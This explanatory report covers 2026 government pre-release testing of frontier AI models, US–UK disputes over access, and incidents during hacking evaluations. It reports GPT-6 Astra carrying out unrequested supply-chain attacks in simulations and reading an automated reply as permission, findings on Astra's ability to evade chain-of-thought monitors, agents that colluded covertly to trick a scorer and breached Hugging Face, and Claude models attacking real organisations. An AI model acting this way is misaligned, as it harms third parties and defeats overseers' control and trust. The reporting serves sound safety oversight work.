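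When a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. Testing is still officially voluntary, but a developer that declines it now has to consider what happened to Fable 5. It also has to consider that Anthropic's decision to let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before launch did not protect it.

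Anthropic responded by promising the US government more support for testing models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. It committed to expanded early access to the models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the government's testers, and computing power for the tests. These commitments would give American testers more access and resources than they had before June. Anthropic made no matching promise to the UK, and it later kept Mythos 5.1 out of UK pre-release testing, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports.

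## GPT-6 Astra: tested before release, reported afterwards

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026 and found that, in simulations, the model sometimes attacked targets nobody had asked it to. The institute's earlier hacking tests had mostly measured how well a model could hack when told to, whereas this one examined what a model would do when told to do something else.

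OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards than it had used before, and later shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because of OpenAI's own tests. In December, UK AISI reported that Astra could also take over a well-protected simulated company network.

### The order of events

Critical is the top level for hacking in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for grading dangerous abilities. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

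| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra is at the Critical level |
| Before 3 September | UK AISI tests Astra (neither side has published the dates) |
| 1 September | OpenAI names Astra its first model at the Critical level |
| 3 September | OpenAI starts the release and publishes a summary of UK AISI's findings |
| 28 September | UK AISI publishes its own account |
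| December | UK AISI reports the Zero Energy test |

In its August warning, OpenAI added that Astra had played no part in the breach of Hugging Face by its agents the month before.

The British findings were therefore public from the first day, though in OpenAI's words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports unfavourable findings, but it gives UK AISI's attack figures for Astra alone. The comparison with older models, which makes Astra look worse, was published 25 days later.

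OpenAI mentions no US government test of Astra, though its agreement with the US centre allows for one.

### What a model can do and what it does unasked

Asking a model to perform a harmful action tests whether it can. To test whether it would do so unprompted, evaluators have to give it a different task in a setting where the harmful action is possible, and the model should not be able to detect that it is being tested.

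In a capability evaluation, which is the first kind of test, testers push the model as hard as they can. Urging the model to misbehave would invalidate the second kind of test, because a model that attacks after being urged to attack is only following instructions. The testers have to build a situation in which misbehaviour is possible and tempting but not requested, and the rate of misbehaviour they measure depends heavily on the situation they choose.

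Evaluation awareness also makes tests of a model's behaviour harder to interpret than tests of its capabilities. A model that recognises a test can still show that it is able to hack, but it may behave well because it has noticed the testers, or badly because it has concluded that its actions have no real consequences.

### The supply-chain test

UK AISI based its new test on recent cases in which AI models had attacked real open-source software, the freely shared code that other programs depend on. One of these cases occurred during UK AISI's own testing in July. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder corrupts shared code like this to harm everyone who installs it.

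The testers gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. Nothing was actually connected, and other AI models simulated every tool and website that Astra tried to use. UK AISI also had OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The summary on UK AISI's site also says that Astra does this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

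Help Net Security doesn't give the number of runs behind these percentages. OpenAI's release-day summary reports the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. No whole number out of 499 rounds to 29.2%, so that later figure must come from different runs or a different way of counting. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published its summary, which may explain the change.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In the 499 runs, the instructions didn't cover whether the internet was off limits. When UK AISI ruled it out more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500. The phrase "despite being told not to" in Help Net Security's headline fits these rare cases much better than the 29.2%. The lower rate still isn't negligible, because a company that set a thousand such tasks under the same conditions would expect about four attacks.

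Astra also seems to have detected that it was near a boundary. In a sample of runs chosen because they were likely to go wrong, it considered the limits of its task every time. It often asked for permission, which the two older models never did, and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as a yes, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The test is fair because an agent working in a company could easily get an equally vague answer, although the reply arguably half invited this reading.

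The main doubt is whether Astra believed its surroundings were real. It often considered that they might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that it is in a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do on the live internet. But other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated just before they attacked real systems, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation offers little protection against real attacks.

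Astra is a much better hacker than GPT-5.6 Sol, which also complicates the comparison between them, because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. UK AISI says Astra also carried out unsanctioned attack activities more often, so skill probably doesn't fully explain the difference. AI models played the deceived developers, so a completed attack in this test doesn't show that real developers would have been deceived.

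### Better behaved or worse?

OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it more reliably acts as its users and developers intend. Most of the published test results support this claim.

| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning in office work | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
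| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed an unrequested supply-chain attack | UK AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The results in the first and last rows are the hardest to reconcile, because both tests check whether a model leaves a hard hacking task to attack something else. OpenAI designed the first test after the Hugging Face breach. It says it didn't train Astra on that scenario, but its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Perhaps Astra learned to avoid the known failure in situations that resemble it, but not in the one UK AISI built. Or Astra may have ignored the limits in UK AISI's test because the simulation was less convincing.

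Apollo Research, a private organisation that looks for deception in AI models, found low rates of misbehaviour in Astra but concluded that they were not substantial evidence either way. Apollo had only three days to test, and Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one of its higher reasoning settings, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5.

Without UK AISI, nearly all the published comparisons would have pointed in the same direction. Its result shows that a developer's tests can miss a kind of failure that a second team finds. It doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, because Astra may well behave better in most situations and worse in this one. UK AISI's tests also covered only a small range of bad behaviour. In one test, it set Astra to work on AI safety research in a simulated company and found no sabotage.

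### Can anyone watch what Astra is doing?

UK AISI also examined how easily other systems can monitor Astra. Models like Astra write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and OpenAI has software that checks it for signs of trouble. This monitoring works less well if the model can solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning, or can control what it writes.

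Astra improved at both. Without writing any reasoning, it could solve about half of the competition maths problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. When UK AISI told Astra to follow an arbitrary rule in its reasoning, Astra complied in 93% of samples, up from 48% for Sol.

UK AISI concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but didn't test whether it does so. The institute ran short of time and couldn't finish testing Astra as an agent, where monitoring matters most. The maths figure may also be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

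OpenAI had the same worry after its own tests. When it told Astra to hide misbehaviour, the model sometimes evaded a monitor that read only its reasoning. Monitors that also saw its actions did much better.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations and restricted its most advanced hacking features to vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak. Under ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of a software flaw, compared with 92% under one form of Daybreak access. OpenAI also gave a version that refuses more requests to accounts it considers risky.

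The most relevant new safeguard is a monitor that can pause or end the conversation if it detects Astra acting outside its user's instructions, which is the kind of behaviour UK AISI had found. But the monitor runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before it intervenes. Some requests from outside software also reach OpenAI without the identifiers needed to link them and stop the agent.

The public record doesn't show that UK AISI prompted any of these changes. OpenAI describes the monitor as an extension of one it already used on its own staff's work. It attributes its tighter internal controls to the Hugging Face breach and to the prospect of a Critical rating. That rating rests on OpenAI's own tests and those of Irregular, a private security company. UK AISI's findings may have added to the case for the monitor, but without the dates of its access, it isn't clear whether the findings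 or the monitor came first.

OpenAI also revised its documentation on 9 September, adding a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. This is close to what the British result suggests, but OpenAI doesn't say what prompted the revision.

OpenAI reports no government test of Astra's safeguards. UK AISI had attacked the safeguards of GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 before release. For Astra, OpenAI relied on its own attacks and on four private organisations, none of which found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. That may be because OpenAI's training worked, but private teams had also missed the attack that UK AISI found on GPT-5. UK AISI tested Astra with the classifiers off, so its tests couldn't show whether the product would stop an attack with them on.

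### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September, the day UK AISI published its findings, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI shelved the model because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

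Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* connects the shelving of GPT-6.1 to the behaviour that UK AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra, but cites no source for the connection. The two models' failures do sound alike. OpenAI had known the British result for at least three and a half weeks, and may have examined GPT-6.1 more closely because of it. But OpenAI also had its own tests for this problem, built after the July breach, and would probably have checked anyway. The reported reason for the shelving does not include any government test of GPT-6.1.

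The decision shows that evidence about a model's behaviour can stop a release, but not how much failure OpenAI will accept. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after UK AISI had seen unrequested attacks in 60 of 499 runs, and it reportedly withheld GPT-6.1 for leaving its authorised scope. Better safeguards or milder failures might justify releasing Astra but not GPT-6.1, but OpenAI hasn't published a failure rate for GPT-6.1 or a limit that either model had to meet.

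### Zero Energy

Three months after the release, UK AISI reported testing what Astra could do when told to attack. The test used Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, UK AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

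Unlike the earlier 32-step range, Zero Energy has no planted route, and its defences are much stronger. They include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate computer for administrators and software that looks for intrusions on individual machines. The models started with a network connection but no login, and the testers told them only that their goal was to gain administrative control of the research section.

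| Model | Result | Median time per success | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes | – | – |

Mathur reports the run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and adds that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

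A perfect score in twelve runs is informative, even though the sample is small. If p is the true success rate, the chance of twelve successes in a row is p¹², which falls to 2.5% when p is about 74%. The result would therefore be unlikely if the true rate were much lower than that. The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes gives a rate of about 72%.

UK AISI attached a long list of caveats, most of which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports. Several made the attack easier than it should have been:

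- The testers had misconfigured a router. The models could make their connections look as if they came from inside the network, and so reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines that faced outwards.
- Nobody was defending the network. The protective software was automatic, with no security team and no AI to respond to an alarm.
- A Windows feature that shields login secrets was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
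- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- OpenAI's safeguards were off.

The router fault matters most because, as UK AISI acknowledges, it meant the models in effect began with the first stage of the break-in already done. The test is therefore good evidence that they can move from a foothold to control of a protected network, but not that they can get in from outside. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the comparison between the models still holds. UK AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test starting points both outside and inside the network.

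Other features of the test may have made the attack harder than a real one. The range had no staff to trick and no forgotten old machines, and the models had no human help. UK AISI therefore treats the results as a minimum. It also notes that few companies today run a network with no cloud services, so it's hard to say how well the results apply to a typical business.

The word "hardened" can mislead here because it can describe either a network with strong settings and nobody monitoring it or a single product at its most secure. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used real software and hardware products on sale at the time as targets. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

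Zero Energy came too late to affect the release of GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI had already rated the model Critical and had been selling it for three months. The British result gave outsiders independent support for that rating.

### The warning to everyone else

The NCSC, which advises British organisations on cyber defence, published its own post alongside the test. In it, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise a share of British company networks on their own. He also warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

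Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. UK AISI's work suggests that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, so he expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. OpenAI's safeguards and user vetting will not help against those models.

His advice was to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, fix flaws within hours instead of days, watch continuously for intruders, and remove old machines that nobody can update or monitor. He also recommended passkeys, tested backups and rehearsals for an attack. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh acknowledges that none of this is new but says it is now more urgent.

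The NCSC's advice is a clearer effect of testing Astra than any change to the model itself. The NCSC published it because of the test and based its call to review old risk assessments on the result. It had given similar advice before, though, and other agencies recommend much the same. The test added a reason to act sooner, and its value depends on how many organisations did. An organisation that had put off replacing an old server might now replace it, which would also protect the organisation from human intruders.

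## The US request to keep new models from British testers

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. It reportedly dropped the request in October, but by then UK AISI had missed one important model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. The dispute was over which country would test new models first, and nobody in Washington seems to have wanted to end British testing altogether.

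| Date in 2026 | Event | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to US organisations only | Anthropic |
| September | UK AISI's director acknowledges the lack of access | The director, in a letter to MPs |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request | Two anonymous sources, then an unnamed British official |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that Washington has reversed it | The newspaper, with no US official on the record |
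| 12 October | A British minister says UK AISI is testing the latest models | The minister, who names one model |

### A model for American organisations

Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners in Project Glasswing. The company announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access in the US and abroad (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). About a week later, the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had.

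An unnamed British government source told the Financial Times that national security officials feared a new trend in which the institute would no longer see the most advanced models. Some officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at Washington's request. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays the report in Russian, adds that nobody had confirmed this suspicion. Anthropic declined to comment. The company's announcement makes the suspicion plausible, but "coordinating" could mean anything from an instruction to a courtesy call. After the suspension of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic might also have withheld the model without being asked.

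*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee. The institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the release that no organisation outside the US had the model. It gave no reason and did not complain. Byrne was already impatient with the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), he told de Zoete that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

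Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on the same day as Mythos 5.1. If the two share an underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do, UK AISI could still buy access to that model through Fable 5.1, the version with more safeguards, like any other customer. But capability tests need the version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had reserved for Americans.

The Cabinet Office avoided criticising Anthropic. Its spokesperson said that UK AISI still worked closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before its release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Astra test was evidence that British testing had not collapsed, but the statement did not explain Anthropic's actions. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* suggested waiting for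 the next launch. If UK AISI received Anthropic's next frontier model before release, Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception.

The next launches came on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

### The request and the reason for it

Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA. They attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not respond.

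The story is well supported for one without a named source, because people in both governments vouched for it. Nobody has published the request, so its terms are unknown, including how long the companies were supposed to wait. Kelly links the request to the models launched on 22 September and calls Opus 5.5 the second model in a month that Anthropic declined to submit, but neither company confirmed to ITPro that it had withheld them.

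The senior official gave Politico two reasons. The US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the models went to partners, and it wanted to go first "because they're American companies".

The security reason makes some sense. A model that finds unknown flaws in software will find them in American networks too, and a government that receives it early can repair its systems before others find the flaws. But this is a better argument for delaying a wide release than for keeping a model from a close ally's testers, who report the flaws they find to the developer. The case for excluding British testers would be stronger if the US feared they might leak the model, but the official is not reported as saying so. The second reason is about ownership and has little to do with security.

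The official also called US review first "our policy with every new frontier model". This is hard to reconcile with testing earlier in the year. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI was one of the few bodies able to examine Mythos and Fable before their release. UK AISI had also tested Astra, for which OpenAI reported no US government test. American agencies may have examined all these models first without anyone mentioning it. But Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard, described the request as a change of policy, which fits the public record better.

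The British government's statement neither confirmed the request nor objected to it. It said UK AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies, and that AI risks "do not stop at national borders". Officials played down the request's likely effect. The timing was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations proposing a leading role for UK AISI in AI safety. He met President Trump on the day of the launches. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

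### What access came back

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters' questions about this, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

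The best support came the next day in a speech by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, who said UK AISI was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that he also described weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, at the UN and at a gathering in Scotland, "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1, which may be why he spoke of retaining access rather than regaining it.

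Gemini 4 Argon is weak evidence about whether the dispute was over, because Google makes it and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not name a model from either company. Asked about access, he said he was very confident that "we will be able to test the latest generation of models", which sounds more like an expectation than a report of tests in progress. He also warned that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

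The reversal looks real, but public evidence confirms it for OpenAI and not for Anthropic, whose model started the dispute. UK AISI's December results on the Zero Energy range included GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's safeguards switched off, so the institute clearly had deep access to a newer OpenAI model by then. No public statement shows that UK AISI has received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, or that it tested Opus 5.5 before or after the launch.

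### Earlier disputes were with companies

The Financial Times called Mythos 5.1 the first major model that a developer had kept from UK AISI before launch, which can only be right if the count starts after such testing became routine. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given UK AISI pre-release access, while Google DeepMind had allowed some. Jack Clark of Anthropic answered that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Practical difficulty was probably part of the explanation, because only two months later UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

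In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking commitments it made at the 2024 Seoul summit. They objected that it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing full details of its safety testing at the same time. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that UK AISI was among the outside testers of Gemini 2.5. But the letter was mainly about what Google had told the public and when, rather than whether testing had happened.

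In both disputes the company could have settled the matter by itself, so MPs and journalists were pressing the right people. A company also had little to lose by giving way.

The June 2026 export order was different because the company could not restore access without Washington's permission. According to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026), the order cut off ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, while some early testers, including the companies Dragos and Cisco, kept a preview version of Mythos. The European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only on 10 September, after months of talks, and did not get Mythos 5.1.

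In August the Financial Times reported that Britain's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models. Mythos 5.1 came out in September.

### The American review

The public knows little about the arrangements for the US review that the White House asked the companies to wait for. The June executive order directed agencies to write a framework for testing hacking ability. A White House official said the agencies had finished it by the early August deadline and were discussing next steps, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The administration kept the framework secret. Prominent organisations on the left and the right wrote a joint letter asking for its release and warning of "a loss of public trust", according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency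 concerns* (2026).

If the US already had a policy of reviewing every model before foreign partners such as Britain see it, that policy would naturally appear in the framework. Outsiders can't check because the framework is secret.

It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. OpenAI said in late June that it had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and had given the authorities details of the few partners with access, according to LB.ua's *Влада США дозволила Anthropic надати доступ до потужної ШІ-моделі Mythos 5* (2026). *check before launch the case for mandatory frontier ai vetting*, from the American think tank Third Way, argues that the government in effect already has a standing veto over releases, and that a defined process should replace it. Companies could refuse such a request, so "veto" may be too strong, but they had seen what happened to Anthropic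 when it refused to withdraw Fable 5.

The US centre that would carry out much of the unclassified work is short of money and staff. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written in July, says the British institute has almost six times the budget and more than three times the staff. If the American budget is $10 million, the two ratios imply British budgets of roughly $80 million and just under $60 million, perhaps because they refer to different years or count different things. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* gives a larger figure of £360 million (about $480 million), but describes it as the government money behind the institute, so comparing it with one year of American funding would exaggerate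 the gap.

The centre also kept losing its leaders. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director.

The centre issued the Kimi K3 assessment with UK AISI on 23 July, then stopped publishing its public reports on how safely AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had suddenly ended. OpenAI had by then asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

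Transformer points out that the developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that CAISI's testing finds less, but developers may leave out findings that the government has classified. CAISI also found the two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. And CAISI's $10 million budget doesn't cover the National Security Agency, which worked with CAISI on the Fable 5 decision and can do classified testing.

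Still, the US was asking UK AISI, which publishes its results, to wait for a smaller American institute that had stopped publishing its own. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

### Closer to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The officials, who had knowledge of the conversations, spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The centre is part of the Commerce Department and had been treated as independent within it.

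Critics worry that political officials could change or suppress its findings, perhaps out of deference to the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, sees a wider move towards treating model safety as a national security question for the executive to decide in secret. He points to Trump's choice of Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Toh fears that this will draw attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He argues that officials should publicly explain such consequential decisions.

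Others think that closeness to the president could give a small, neglected office more prominence and perhaps more money. The Fable 5 case gives this view some support, because Anthropic could not ignore the testers' objections to its first fix while the administration kept the model offline. The company could have ignored the same objections from a technical office with no political backing.

The two sides are partly talking about different things, impact and assurance. Being close to the president may well increase the centre's impact, because officials who can stop a release will hear its findings sooner. But it adds no assurance if outsiders never see the findings or can't tell whether someone softened them. Publishing the results, even late and with dangerous details removed, would answer much of the criticism without moving the centre further from the president. The informal arrangement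 has none of the safeguards that a formal one might include, such as a rule that staff can publish findings the White House dislikes.

It is also unclear whether the government wants to be the main tester. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted private evaluators. On 9 September, amid the reports about Mythos 5.1, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an organisation that had reviewed the cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked, in comments to the Associated Press, what role government testing would then play. Private teams can be very good, but the company being tested chooses them, limits what they see and can stop using them.

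### Two permissions

To test a model, UK AISI needs the developer to provide it and, since 2026, also needs the US government not to object. A US objection is the greater threat to its work. If one company refuses, the institute can still test other companies' models, but a request from the US government can affect every American developer at once. The institute has few alternatives, because firms based in the US and China develop most of the leading models.

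This leaves the institute with more dependable access to Chinese open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, than to closed models from the United States, Britain's closest ally.

A rule that the US goes first would not necessarily end British pre-deployment testing. If a developer submits a model 30 days before release and US agencies finish in ten, UK AISI has 20 days left. By its own early estimates, that is enough for a first screen and probably for some expert work. If the US review takes all 30 days, British testers can only start on release day, and the developer has to patch any flaws they find in a product people are already using, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. The two countries could avoid most of this problem by testing at the same time, as they roughly did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024.

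The companies' promises to Parliament also depend on access. At a hearing of Byrne's committee, OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said the company would investigate at once if British agencies or UK AISI warned of a danger, and could pause training or deployment of a model it controlled. Lord Booth Smith, for Anthropic, said the company would withdraw a model if those bodies presented convincing evidence that it was unsafe, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. These commitments are useful, but British testers can hardly produce such evidence about a model they have not been allowed to test.

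Dependence could also make testers timid, since an institute that embarrasses a developer or the developer's government risks losing access to the next model. UK AISI does not seem to have become timid. On 28 September, four days after Politico's story and two weeks before the reported reversal, it published its finding that Astra sometimes attacked targets it had not been asked to attack. The British government was more careful, and its statements on Mythos 5.1 contained no criticism of Anthropic or the White House.

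Opinions differ on how long the arrangement can last. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, said that any British AI strategy relying on UK AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". He argues that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network that needs early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The October reversal is evidence against the strongest version of this argument, because a government determined to keep its models to itself would not have given way so soon. The arrangement could still prove unreliable beyond two years, as McBride suggests.

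Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, and listed the lack of legal powers over access among ten gaps in British safeguards. A law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give a developer a commercial reason to press its own government to permit the testing. Such a law would have done little about Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering that model to anyone in Britain.

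## Incidents during testing in 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real companies or tried to deceive real people during a hacking test. The tests were meant to involve attacks on simulated targets only. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their own models, and UK AISI was testing models from both companies.

### The breach of Hugging Face

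On 11 July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents obtained some private data and credentials for internal systems. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that the agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline, but the agents found ways to exchange messages, reach the internet and cheat together. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of this to 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. Those tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed.

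OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and another outside organisation, Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting answers they already had. The attack gained them nothing because OpenAI's scorer didn't run the check they were trying to get round.

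OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing. Agents began leaving each other messages during training on 12 May, and an internal team saw some of this activity in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about it. OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted the tests, but by 8 July the agents were communicating again. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

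The outside investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, since three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. However, they relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, and they describe those tools as often unreliable. OpenAI also chose which dates they could examine and excluded its safeguards and its response from the investigation. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, which had little reason to invent them.

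### Anthropic searches its own records

On 23 July Anthropic began looking for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. All six took place in environments run by Irregular, the security company that later assessed GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them with it.

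Three models were involved:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose infrastructure the model then entered.
- An internal research model broke into a company's web application, and stopped once it had worked out that the company was real.

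In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems in January. Before Anthropic disclosed this case, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, had written to the company that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the first three incidents. The fourth supports his criticism, since Anthropic didn't notice it for about seven months and missed it in its first search.

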